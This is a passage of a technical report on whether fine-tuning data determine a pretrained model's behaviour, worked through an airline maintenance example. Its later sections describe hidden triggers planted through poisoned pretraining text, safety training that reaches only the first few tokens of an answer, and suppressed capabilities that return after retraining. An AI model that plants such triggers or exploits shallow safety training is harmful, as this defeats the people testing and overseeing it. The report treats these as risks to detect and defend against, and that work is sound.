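If the department uploads its reports for the provider to do the fine-tuning, it also has to trust that the provider used those reports and nothing else. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check this that doesn't require the provider to reveal the weights. The provider first publishes a hash of the base model. During fine-tuning, it divides the calculation into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps. It saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the customer. The customer later picks blocks at random. A secure area of the provider's processor, which the provider cannot tamper with, repeats the calculation for those blocks and compares the results.

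If 1% of the blocks are wrong, a check of 300 random blocks has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong block. A cryptographic proof covering the whole calculation would be less likely to miss an error, but Jin and colleagues cite a system that can add as much as 15 minutes to the time a 13-billion-parameter model takes to generate one token.

Verifiable training would let the department state with confidence that its approved data, an identified base model and the agreed settings produced the finished model. This would fill a gap in the evidence, but it would not show whether the data were good. The hash identifies the base model but contains no information about how the provider trained it.

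### Verification data that the base model may have seen

According to Winter and colleagues, the usual standard for test data is that the developer does not even see them during development. A pretrained model has two developers, and the department can withhold its verification reports only from its own engineers.

In the United States, airlines must report certain kinds of defect to the Federal Aviation Administration, which publishes the reports in a searchable database. A provider that collects public web pages may have collected these reports too, perhaps with a description of the repair.

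Suppose a model gets a fraction *e* of new reports wrong, and that contamination of this kind affects a fraction *c* of the verification reports. If the model has memorised the answers to those, its measured error rate is

(1 − *c*) × *e*

If the true error rate is 10%, 40% of the reports are contaminated, and the model makes no errors on those, the department would measure an error rate of 6%. Memorisation is rarely that complete, so this is close to a worst case. But understating the error rate is dangerous, and a larger sample from the same contaminated source would make the department more confident in the wrong figure.

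Without access to the pretraining data, an integrator can look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. It can give the base model the first half of a report and see whether the model completes it word for word. It can also compare performance on the suspect reports with performance on newly written ones of similar difficulty. If the data was published as a list, the integrator can compare the probability the model assigns to the published order with the probabilities it assigns to random shuffles. If the model was not trained on the list, the published order is no more likely to score highly than a random one. If the published order scores higher than 99 of 100 shuffles, the provider probably trained on the list.

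All of these methods are better at confirming contamination than at ruling it out, so a clean result is weak evidence that the verification data were absent from pretraining. A model that learned the answer from a paraphrase or a translation would not reproduce the original word for word. The shuffling test works only if the pretraining data contained the list in its published order, and it needs the model's probabilities, which some providers do not reveal. Comparisons with newer reports can mislead because those reports may concern different aircraft or use different words.

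New private data avoid most of this difficulty. Reports that mechanics write after the department has downloaded the weights cannot have been in the pretraining data. The department should still remove test reports that closely resemble its fine-tuning examples, since mechanics often describe a recurring fault on the same aircraft in almost the same words. If the department uses the model through an interface, it also needs the provider to agree not to train on the test reports and not to replace the model without notice.

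But new data accumulate slowly. At 40 reports a day, three months yield about 3,650 reports, of which 2%, or 73, would be in the most urgent class. Even if version A classified all 73 correctly, the department could be 95% confident only that version A misses fewer than about 4% of urgent defects. After a year, with about 290 urgent reports and still no misses, that upper limit would fall to about 1%, provided that the fleet and the reporting forms had not changed.

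## How far fine-tuning data determine behaviour on the intended task

Even if the department's 24,000 reports meet the data requirements, the assurance argument also depends on its second premise, that those reports determine how version A classifies defects and how version B advises mechanics. This premise fails to the extent that the base model's features or faults carry over into the work for which the department fine-tuned it, which is called inheritance. The department wants some inheritance, such as the base model's command of English, but it is hard to find out what else the two versions inherit.

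### A model simple enough to solve

A linear model multiplies each feature of an input by a parameter and adds up the results. Let the rows of a matrix *X* be the training inputs, *y* the correct answers and θ the parameters. Gradient descent reduces the squared error ½‖*X*θ − *y*‖² by repeatedly moving θ a small distance against the gradient, *X*ᵀ(*X*θ − *y*). This gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so no step can move θ in a direction at right angles to all of them. Training that starts from θ₀ therefore ends at

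θ∗ = θ₀ + *X*⁺(*y* − *X*θ₀)

The bracket contains the starting model's errors on the training examples. *X*⁺, the pseudoinverse of *X*, converts those errors into the smallest parameter change that corrects them, leaving the rest of θ₀ unchanged.

Suppose two linear models, each with two features, are fine-tuned on the same single example, with input (1, 0) and correct output 2. The first starts with weights θ₀ = (0, 5) and ends with (2, 5), while the second starts with (0, 0) and ends with (2, 0). Both then fit the example perfectly, but on the input (1, 1) the first outputs 7 and the second outputs 2. Nothing in the training data favours either output.

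Training on 24,000 copies of the same example would not change this, but if the data also include the input (0, 1) with answer 0, both models end at (2, 0). Once the training inputs cover every direction, *X*⁺*X* is the identity matrix, so θ₀ cancels out of the formula and the data alone determine the final parameters. How far the data determine the result depends on how many directions the examples cover, and the number of examples is a poor guide to that.

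Developers often add a penalty on large parameters, which would gradually shrink the leftover 5, but fine-tuning is usually too short for this to help. With a learning rate of 0.00002, a penalty of 0.01 and 10,000 steps, a common form of the penalty would reduce the 5 to 4.99.

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) points out that the argument also works for a linear classifier. If there are fewer fine-tuning examples than features, some directions in feature space must lie outside the span of the data. A base model that depends strongly on one of those directions will still do so after fine-tuning.

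### What carries over to deep networks

A language model has billions of weights and the department has 24,000 reports, so the data may leave much about the weights undetermined. However, the result that the part of the weights the data do not constrain keeps its starting value does not hold for a deep network, because the network's layers multiply one another.

A small extension of the example shows why. The model now computes *v*(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂) and starts from *v* = 1, *b*₁ = 0 and *b*₂ = 5, which gives the same answers as θ₀ = (0, 5). Training adjusts all three numbers in very small steps to fit the same example. The second feature is always zero in training, so *b*₂ stays at 5. But *v* rises to about 1.6, because increasing it helps to fit the example. On the input (1, 1), the second feature now contributes 1.6 × 5 = 8, and the model answers 10 instead of 7. Training has changed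 the model's response to a feature about which the data contained no information.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proved a general result of this kind for two-layer linear networks in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They then looked for the effect in image classifiers by comparing full fine-tuning with training only a new output layer on a frozen base model. They used ten tests in which the images differed from the fine-tuning images. In one test, the fine-tuning data showed black bears and sloth bears, and the test images showed brown bears and polar bears.

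| Method | Average accuracy on familiar kinds of image | Average accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| New output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Output layer first, then all weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning did better on data like the fine-tuning set. It did worse on other data, except in two tests whose images closely resembled that set. The combined method did best because its second stage starts with a trained output layer, which needs little further adjustment, so this stage changes the earlier layers less.

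Kumar and colleagues also measured how far full fine-tuning moved the network's internal descriptions of images. In the test with the bears, the descriptions moved an average distance of 0.0188 for familiar kinds of image and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. As the theory predicts, the descriptions of familiar images moved further, but those of unfamiliar images moved almost 90% as far. In a real network, then, the data do not control the unconstrained behaviour, and the base model's behaviour does not reliably predict it. If the airline buys a new type of aircraft, testing the base model on reports about it would not show how version A will classify those reports.

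### Equal scores, different models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on ordinary test data. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other inputs, as the two linear models did on (1, 1).

An experiment with BERT, an early language model, separates the effect of pretraining from that of fine-tuning. Researchers pretrained BERT five times on the same text, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training. They then fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times, again changing only the seed. One task was to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did this about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers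 also checked whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to a sentence about a man than to one about a woman, and did the same for many other occupations. In some models these differences followed the real share of women in each occupation much more closely than in others, with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7. A model's ordinary test score barely predicted how high this correlation would be.

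The published statistics let us estimate how much of the variation came from the pretraining seed. It accounted for about 30% of the variation in reliance on gender, and the fine-tuning seed accounted for the rest. In another task, the models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The pretraining seed accounted for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy when the test sentences came from the same genres as the fine-tuning data. It accounted for about half when they came from other genres, although accuracy there still varied by less than one percentage point. On sentences with added spelling errors, where accuracy varied more, the share was about 55%, which is a concern for a department whose mechanics write in abbreviations.

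These figures probably understate the effect of choosing a different base model, since two providers' models differ in much more than a seed. But the effect of the fine-tuning seed is not a problem specific to the department's argument, because a developer who trains from scratch also has to choose a seed and may get a model that behaves unexpectedly. The strong claim fails only to the extent that the base model adds further variation.

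The results do not suggest that integrators should avoid pretrained models. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) evaluated more than 500 models on five properties, including accuracy on shifted data and the ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs. The properties were largely independent, which fits the idea that good results on one test leave much about a model's behaviour unknown. Fine-tuning a large pretrained model also tended to improve the combined score across the five properties. A base model can therefore make a product more reliable overall and still contribute particular faults that the fine-tuning data do not reveal.

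### Biases that transfer

Salman and colleagues tested whether a base model's bias survives fine-tuning on data that do not contain the relevant feature. They pretrained a classifier on photographs in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did, then fine-tuned it to distinguish dogs from cats using photographs without people. The presence of a person still strongly affected the model's answers, whether they had fine-tuned only the output layer or all the weights. This is close to the linear example, with people as the second feature.

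Salman and colleagues found the same effect without planting anything. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, includes a tennis ball class, and models pretrained on it associate a yellow circle with that class. The researchers fine-tuned such a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small images with ten classes, none of which is a tennis ball. Pasting a yellow circle onto the test images skewed the fine-tuned model's answers towards some of the ten classes. A model trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 did not have this weakness. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, about twice as many as the department has reports, and carefully reviewing all of them would not have revealed the problem.

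Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found more mixed results with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. In one task, the fine-tuned model identified people's occupations from online biographies. It recognised surgeons more often when the biography used "he" than when it used "she". This gap changed little when the researchers reduced the base model's gender associations, or even when they started from random weights. The make-up of the fine-tuning data explained most of the variation between occupations. This part of the experiment supports the second premise.

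Steed and colleagues then tried to remove the bias by changing the fine-tuning data, and mostly failed. Balancing the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation left the pattern of errors almost unchanged. In a second task, recognising abusive comments, the model wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned certain groups of people. The researchers deleted every comment that mentioned those groups from the fine-tuning data, but the pretrained model's errors still followed nearly the same pattern as before, with a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.09 for a model that started from random weights. They suspect that the base model had learned from the web that some of the words for these groups often appear in insults, and that it relied on this association because it saw no fine-tuning examples to the contrary.

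If the maintenance department deleted the reports that underrate slow hydraulic leaks, the data set would be accurate again, but the fine-tuned model's ratings of slow leaks would then depend on the base model. Correcting the labels would take longer, but the department's engineers would still decide how urgent those leaks are.

### Biases that fine-tuning overwrites

Examples that contradict a bias can work much better than deletion. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) pretrained an image model to tell men from women, so that its internal representations emphasised gender. They then fine-tuned it on 1,024 photographs of faces to recognise one attribute at a time, such as earrings or bags under the eyes, and compared it with models whose pretraining was less gendered. The gendered base model produced more bias than any of the others for four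 of the eleven attributes. The effect was stronger where the attribute was hard to see and where it was correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data.

The choice of base model mattered less with more fine-tuning data. It stopped mattering at about 512 photographs for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. The department has 24,000 reports, but only about 480 are in the most urgent class, and those cover many kinds of defect.

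Wang and Russakovsky then changed the composition of the data while keeping its size the same. In the original set, women made up 20% of the faces with bags under the eyes. A model built on a popular base model wrongly detected bags under men's eyes 46 percentage points more often than under women's. Raising the women's share to 30% reduced the gap to 27 points with no loss in overall performance. At 40%, the gap was 5 points and overall performance fell slightly.

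A similar approach worked for objects that look different in different parts of the world. The researchers fine-tuned models on 128 images, 10% of them from a geographically diverse collection, and tested the models on photographs from that collection. A base model pretrained mostly on images from richer countries reached 8.4% accuracy, and one pretrained on more diverse images reached 13.1%. When 20% of the fine-tuning images came from the diverse collection, the first base model reached 21.7%. These accuracies are all low, but the small change to the fine-tuning data raised accuracy more than the change of base model did.

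Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion because they froze most layers. That is only part of the explanation, since the effect of people in the dog photographs also survived full fine-tuning. The content of the new data reconciles the two sets of experiments. Salman and colleagues planted a yellow square on some dog photographs in the pretraining data. They found that full fine-tuning removed the square's influence if it also appeared at random across all the classes in the new data. Fine-tuning on the same data with the base model frozen did not remove it completely. In these experiments, overwriting the bias required both examples that contradicted it and full fine-tuning.

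The best fine-tuning sets in Wang and Russakovsky's experiments were deliberately made to differ from the data the model would receive in use, to compensate for the base model. A set that meets every requirement for relevance and balance could therefore be wrong for a particular base model, and a set that compensates for one base model could overcorrect another. To choose which examples to add, the department has to know or guess what the base model gets wrong.

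The largest model in these experiments, BERT, had 340 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The experiments show that inheritance and overwriting both happen and suggest what influences them, but the numbers of examples they used don't indicate how many a current language model would need.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Research on larger language models has also asked what fine-tuning adds. *LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining. Alignment, which here means training a model to respond as a helpful assistant, mainly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough to align a model. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model, LLaMA, on 1,000 prompts and responses, with varied prompts and a consistent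 style of response. According to an expert's answer reproduced in *OpenScholar* (2024), people judged the resulting responses as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases.

If the hypothesis is true, it undermines the second premise for version B. The model would learn from the 24,000 pieces of advice to write like the department's engineers, but its information about fuel pumps would come mostly from pretraining. It could therefore give wrong advice confidently and in the engineers' style.

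*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that LIMA mainly tested conversation, where a better answer often needs only a change of style. Such tests cannot show whether fine-tuning improves reasoning or whether a model can learn and use facts from after its pretraining. The objection matters for the department because a revised repair limit is a new fact, which a change of style cannot supply.

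Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training strengthens whatever succeeds, complicates the dispute. It can only strengthen attempts that the model makes. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has about a 6% chance of containing a success. If training raises that success rate to nine in ten, the model becomes far more useful, but a defender of the hypothesis could say that the model had the ability all along. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what it means to have an ability.

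*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the hypothesis precise by defining the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks need a very long program from scratch but only a short one if the program can use a pretrained model. For mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions, programs of a few kilobytes were enough to get strong performance from pretrained models. Across stages of training, strong performance often required programs of megabytes or gigabytes after pretraining alone, while less than a kilobyte could be enough after post-training.

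On this account both sides are partly right. Pretraining makes good performance possible, and post-training makes it far easier to get. The same measure can be applied to version A. Choosing one of four classes takes two bits, so the department's 24,000 labels contain at most 48,000 bits, or 6 kilobytes. By comparison, a model with seven billion parameters occupies about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Six kilobytes could be plenty to select the right behaviour from what the model can already do, but it is too little to hold much of the knowledge on which that behaviour depends.

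*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested the hypothesis by isolating the superficial part of what a model had learned from alignment. The researchers added only that part to the unaligned model and compared the result with the fully aligned model on mathematics, safety, toxicity and truthfulness. The superficial part accounted for much of the improvement, especially in safety and toxicity, but not all of it, so the strict version of the hypothesis is too strong. How much of a fine-tuned model's behaviour comes from fine-tuning depends on the task, and an integrator cannot assume the answer for its own task.

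### How much each method changes

An integrator can choose a method that alters more of the base model, and might hope that this gives its data more control.

| Method | What training can change | What remains of the base model |
|---|---|---|
| New output layer | How the product uses the base model's internal descriptions | The descriptions themselves, with any distinctions they lack |
| Low-rank adapter of rank 8 | Each adapted layer's response to 8 directions of its input | The same layer's response to the other directions |
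| Full fine-tuning | All the weights, usually by a little | Nothing for certain, but in practice a great deal |
| Continued pretraining | All the weights, usually over many more steps | Mostly what the new text does not touch |

The entry for adapters follows from how they are built. If a layer takes 4,096 numbers as input, an adapter of rank 8 first reduces them to 8. The input can vary in 4,088 independent directions without affecting those 8 numbers, and the layer responds to variation in those directions exactly as it did before fine-tuning. The whole model's behaviour can change more than this suggests, because adapters in earlier layers alter the layer's input. In the experiments on subliminal learning, the smallest adapter had a larger effect than full fine-tuning on the same data.

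With full fine-tuning, how deep the changes go depends heavily on how long training lasts. Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, fine-tuned a smaller version of BERT on various tasks and then tested what its layers still encoded about language. In one test, a simple classifier had to tell from a layer's output whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. Using the top layer, the classifier was right 83% of the time before fine-tuning, 78% after fine-tuning on 7,000 pairs of questions, and 54%, little better than guessing, after fine-tuning on 364,000 pairs. The second layer hardly changed in either case.

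The researchers then trained on the large and small data sets for the same number of steps, and most of the difference disappeared. The number of updates had changed the model, while the variety of the examples had contributed little. An integrator can therefore change a base model deeply by training for a long time on a narrow set of reports. This would erase some of what the model learned in the provider's training, but the reports would still not determine its behaviour on anything they do not cover, just as 24,000 copies of one example did not determine the second parameter.

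Continued pretraining is more promising in this respect because it draws on different data. The model also learns from every word of the text it predicts, rather than from a single label per report. If the department trains the base model on its maintenance manuals before fine-tuning, the training data will cover many more of the relevant parts, faults and phrases. The model might learn from the manuals that "within limits" and "not within limits" lead to different actions. But the manuals do not sort defects into the department's four urgency classes, so the model still has to learn those from the labelled reports.

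### When the premise is most nearly true

The premise is most plausible for a narrow classifier like version A, when the reports it receives in service closely resemble the fine-tuning data. Those data should contain enough examples of each important distinction, including examples that contradict what a model might have learned from general text. If a flickering light is sometimes serious, the data should include reports in which it is. The training method must also let the model learn from those examples, which is a reason to update more than the output layer unless tests show that the base model already makes the distinctions.

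These conditions will hold for common defects and fail for some rare ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes inputs outside the operating domain from inputs inside it that the model has not properly learned, such as a traffic sign that appears in only a few training images. A monitor that recognises such inputs could send unfamiliar reports to an engineer, so that the department relies on the premise only where its data contain many similar reports. However, if the monitor works from the base model's descriptions of the reports, it will miss any distinction that the base model misses.

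The department can also measure inheritance directly by adapting D'Amour and colleagues' design. It would fine-tune several base models on the same reports, repeat the fine-tuning of each with different seeds, and compare the resulting models' answers on new reports. Suppose that models with the same base disagree on 2% of reports and models with different bases on 5%. The extra three percentage points are a rough estimate of how often the choice of base model determines the class. At 40 reports a day, that is a little more than one a day. An engineer could read the reports on which the models disagree.

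Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. Most providers train on much of the same public text, so several base models may make the same mistake about which defects are minor. The comparison shows how much depends on the choice between available base models, but it cannot detect a fault that all of them have. The department would still need to test for particular suspected faults, for example with pairs of reports that differ only in the word "not".

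For version B, the premise is unlikely to hold in any useful sense. The 24,000 pieces of advice can determine the tone and length of the model's answers and what it says about repairs that come up every week. When a mechanic describes a defect that none of them covers, the model will still write a fluent answer, but most of the content will have to come from whatever maintenance text the provider happened to collect for pretraining.

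## What survives fine-tuning: capabilities, dispositions and hidden triggers

The second premise was about the department's own task. The third is that fine-tuning has removed everything else that pretraining left in the model, or that whatever remains cannot become active in use. Persistence means that something survives fine-tuning but does not show in ordinary use.

Capabilities, dispositions and responses to hidden triggers can all survive fine-tuning, and a test that reveals one of these can easily miss the others. A capability is something the model can do under some input, or after a little further training, even if it normally doesn't. Version B, which writes advice to mechanics, may be able to reproduce a repair procedure for an aircraft the airline has never owned. A disposition is a tendency to behave a certain way across many inputs, such as agreeing with whatever diagnosis the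 mechanic suggests. A hidden trigger is a rare input that produces a response the model otherwise never gives, like the planted string of characters that made version A put a report in its lowest class.

### A count that seemed to disappear

It is hard to tell whether fine-tuning has deleted a capability from a large language model, because nobody has a full list of what the model could do beforehand. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, avoided this problem by training small networks on artificial tasks. In their main experiment, a network learned to count how often a particular letter occurred in a string of letters. In one version, 99.9% of the examples were about the letter *a* and 0.1% were about *b*.

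The researchers then fine-tuned the network to count only *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string contained one more *b* than *a*, so the network could get the right answer by counting the *a*s, as before, and adding one. If *f*(*x*) is the old count, the network only had to learn *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *g*(*n*) = *n* + 1. Jain and colleagues call *g* a wrapper, meaning a small change around an old capability that leaves that capability intact.

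After this fine-tuning, the network counted *b* well only in strings where the shortcut still worked, and its accuracy at counting *a* had collapsed. When the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, the network became better at counting *a* again and worse at counting *b*. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on one layer's output, could also still recover the number of *a*s. Both results are evidence that the old capability survived, which the network's answers alone did not show.

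Further training on the old task restored the capability in between 100 and 1,000 steps if pretraining had included many examples about *b*, and in about 3,000 steps if it had included few. A comparison network that had learned to count only *b* needed 4,500 steps and a larger learning rate to count *a* perfectly. The fine-tuned network therefore had a large head start in the first case and a modest one in the second.

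Jain and colleagues repeated the exercise with language models that write short children's stories with requested features, such as a plot twist. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists, then trained them to write twists again. The table compares one of these models with a control model whose pretraining data contained no twists.

| Steps of training to write twists | Stories with a twist, model pretrained on twists | Stories with a twist, control model |
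|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

At the start, counting twists could not have distinguished the model that had hidden a capability from the one that had never had it. The department would have the same problem if it asked version B about other aircraft and got no answers.

These results come from fine-tuning at low learning rates, a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining average, which is common practice. When pretraining had included few examples about *b*, the probe recovered less of the old count at the higher of these rates. In a related set-up, the higher rate also changed which letters the network relied on when the data did not offer the shortcut.

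### The first few words of an answer

Providers rely on safety training, a form of fine-tuning, to stop a model from giving harmful answers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that much of its effect could come from changing how an answer begins. The researchers gave 330 harmful requests to versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B that had no safety training. Llama gave a harmful answer to 68.6% of the requests and Gemma to 85.4%. When the researchers made the same models begin each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figures fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The models had already learned in pretraining that text that starts with a refusal usually continues as one.

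Qi and colleagues then measured where the two versions of each model differed. At each position in a harmful answer, let *p*(*v*) be the probability that the safety-trained version gives to the next token *v* (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and let *q*(*v*) be the probability from the version without safety training. The difference between them is

D = Σ *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*))

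where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. D is zero if the two versions make identical predictions. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once an answer had got past its opening, safety training had little influence on the rest.

This happens because nothing in the training teaches the model to recover from a bad start. People who write example answers do not start a harmful one and then break off to refuse. When training rewards the model's own answers, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever goes on to produce the harmful text that would lower its reward. When the researchers added examples that begin badly and then turn into refusals, fine-tuning changed the models' behaviour further into the answer, and the models became harder to mislead.

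Version B could develop a similar weakness. If every piece of advice in the fine-tuning data opens by naming the aircraft type and the system, the model may learn that opening thoroughly but still revert to its pretrained behavior by the fifth paragraph. A reviewer should therefore read test answers to the end, and the department should include some long answers in the test.

Qi and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024, but later work mostly supports their findings. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current language models as concentrated in the first few tokens. Its method trains a model to assess the request before deciding how to respond, which spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment.

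More encouragingly, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a linear probe on a model's activations could tell harmful responses from harmless ones. The probe read the activations at the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, which the researchers inserted at various points in a response. The distinction became clearer deeper into the response. A model can therefore keep writing harmful text while its activations carry a clear sign that the text is harmful. An integrator with access to the weights could use that sign to monitor the model, but the sign alone would not show that the model would stop.

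### Drift and relearning

A model may also move back towards its pretrained behaviour after further training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls this elasticity and explains it in terms of data compression. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits, so compression measures how well the model has retained each body of training data. Further training worsens the compression of each data set by an amount inversely related to its size, so compression worsens much more for a small alignment set than for the huge pretraining set.

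The department's 24,000 reports might come to 2.4 million words, whereas providers train on trillions. If the pattern holds, later training on something else would weaken what the model learned from the reports long before it affected what the model learned in pretraining. In the experiments, the effect grew with the size of the model and the amount of pretraining data, so it would be worse in current models. But the theory depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and cost prevented the researchers from testing it systematically across the whole of pretraining and alignment. The finding is a reason for the department to repeat all its safety tests whenever it retrains version B, but it is a weaker basis for predicting how far the model will drift.

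Unlearning is an attempt to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. An integrator that found something unwanted in a base model could try it, but the knowledge may return. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites experiments in which the suppressed information came back after training aimed at recovering it, after harmless training on unrelated tasks, or when somebody rephrased the question, which a mechanic could do by accident.

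In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) studied a related technique, which suppresses a behaviour by editing the weights directly. They suppressed refusals of harmful requests in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the edited models on an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, in which about 0.1% of the answers were refusals. On average, the edit lost 69% of its effect. It lost only 2% in a separate experiment with reinforcement learning and different data. A second edit, which made answers shorter, survived the ordinary fine-tuning in three models and largely or wholly disappeared in the other two.

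The edit to the weights had hardly changed even where the habit of refusing came back. Fine-tuning had reversed only 0.4% of it on average, so the models must have recovered the behaviour in some other way. Refusing was desirable here, but if the department had edited out a bad habit, checking that the edit was still in place would have falsely reassured it. Very few examples may also be enough to bring a habit back. In a set of 24,000 reports, 0.1% is only 24, which a random check could easily miss.

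### Traces of individual pretraining examples

Fine-tuned models can reveal which examples a provider used in pretraining. In *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*, Abascal, Wu and colleagues (2023) pretrained image classifiers and fine-tuned them for other tasks. They then used only the fine-tuned model's output probabilities to infer whether a given image had been in the pretraining set. Half of the images had been in the set, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

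The researchers' guesses were right 75% of the time with direct access to the base model, and 69% of the time when they trained only a new output layer to sort similar images into broader classes. Training more of the layers made the guesses less reliable. Their accuracy fell to 53% when fine-tuning adjusted every layer and the new task was to recognise pet breeds, which bore little relation to the pretraining classes. For a language model with 283 million parameters, the guesses were right 61% of the time after fine-tuning on one topic-sorting task and 56% of the time after fine-tuning on another that was less like the pretraining text.

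Version A is also a classifier on top of a pretrained network. The department can reduce this leakage by showing users only the chosen class, since the method needs the probabilities. Protecting the fine-tuning stage does not help much. Abascal and colleagues also fine-tuned with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much a model can reveal about any one training example, and this protected the fine-tuning examples but not the pretraining ones.

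The models were small and the language experiments limited, so these percentages are weak evidence of how much a current model would leak. But they do show that a narrow classifier's output can depend on its pretraining data as well as its fine-tuning data. In some of these experiments, a single pretraining image measurably changed the probabilities for classes introduced only in fine-tuning.

### Hidden triggers

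Researchers have planted hidden triggers in language models, and some of the triggers survived later safety training. A trigger can survive because nothing in the fine-tuning data involves it, which is much the same reason that a weight kept its starting value in the linear example.

An attacker can plant a trigger without access to the provider's systems, because much pretraining text comes from the public web. Souly and colleagues found that the number of corrupted examples matters more than their share, in both pretraining and fine-tuning. A few hundred corrupted pretraining documents were enough for every size of model they tried, up to 13 billion parameters.

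Ordinary verification is almost useless against a hidden trigger. The department receives 40 reports a day, or about 14,600 a year. If version A classifies every one correctly, this shows only that the trigger did not appear in them or did not change the answer. Searching for the trigger is no better. There are about 95 million billion strings of 12 lower-case letters, and testing a million every second would take 3,000 years. A trigger could also be a phrase, a topic or a style of writing, which this search would not cover.

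Fine-tuning can remove an association if the data contradict it. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, a yellow square planted in the pretraining images lost its influence once it appeared at random in the fine-tuning data. But the department cannot add examples of a trigger it has not found. It can make some triggers less likely to reach the model, for instance by replacing any word or code that is not in the airline's own glossary. That would stop a nonsense string, but not a trigger made of ordinary maintenance terms.

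### Forgetting, and capabilities that nobody can reach

Fine-tuning can remove some of what a model learned in pretraining. Long fine-tuning almost erased information about word order from the top layer of Mehrafarin and colleagues' model, although the second layer hardly changed. Abascal and colleagues found only a faint trace of the pretraining images after training every layer on an unfamiliar task. Jain and colleagues' own networks changed more at a higher learning rate. However, an integrator has little control over what long training removes, and useful knowledge may be lost too.

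A better objection is that most demonstrations of persistence rely on changing the model in ways a user cannot. A mechanic who types a question into version B cannot delete neurons or run 300 steps of training. If the department keeps the weights on its own machines and checks their hash, nobody can use these methods to revive a capability without the department knowing. Relearning experiments show that a capability is probably still present, but the department has to determine separately whether any permitted input can elicit it. Aviation software engineers similarly distinguish a function that is absent from one that is present but cannot run.

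This argument works well against unwanted capabilities in version A, because version A can only return one of four classes. It does not work against hidden triggers, because a trigger does its harm through a permitted output. Version A has to be able to return the lowest class for a loose armrest, so a trigger could make it return that class for a fuel leak.

Restricting the input would help with triggers too. If mechanics reported defects on a form with 12 aircraft systems, 5 flight phases and 20 fault codes, there would be 1,200 possible reports. The department could test every one, so no trigger would go untested. But an airline with such a form could write the urgency of each combination in a table and would hardly need a language model. Version A is useful because it accepts free text, which also makes exhaustive testing impossible.

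Version B does not limit its input or output, so the department would have to show that no plausible wording leads to the unwanted material. The experiments with rephrased questions make that hard to believe. An output filter could block some of this material, such as part numbers that don't belong to the airline's fleet, but the safety argument would then depend on the filter as well as on the fine-tuning data.

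### Removing material before pretraining

Removing a capability that a model has already learned is unreliable, so the alternative is to prevent the model from learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology text that could be relevant to weapons. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on all the text and some on filtered text. The filter searched for listed terms and either removed documents containing at least two of them immediately or sent them to a classifier for a closer check. The strictest version removed 8.4% of the main pretraining documents. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects.

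The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, but the models were still resistant after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of the best of these safeguards, but it left the filtered models' scores on the biology questions unchanged.

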